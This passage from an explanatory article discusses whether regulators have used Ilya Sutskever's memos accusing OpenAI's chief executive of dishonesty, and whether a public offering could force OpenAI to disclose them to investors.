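It is unclear whether any regulator or legislature has used the memos. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, looked into OpenAI's restructuring and did not object to it. They were examining the company's new legal form, and no source connects their decisions to Sutskever's accusations. They finished in October 2025, before his deposition became public, although they could have obtained the memos privately. Judge Gonzalez Rogers also kept their conclusions from the jury, because nobody from either office was going to testify and answer questions about them.

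OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public could make the accusations matter to investors. A company going public has to disclose serious risks to its business, and its lawyers would have to consider whether sworn testimony about the chief executive's honesty is one of them. It is not known whether OpenAI has mentioned the memos in any securities filing.
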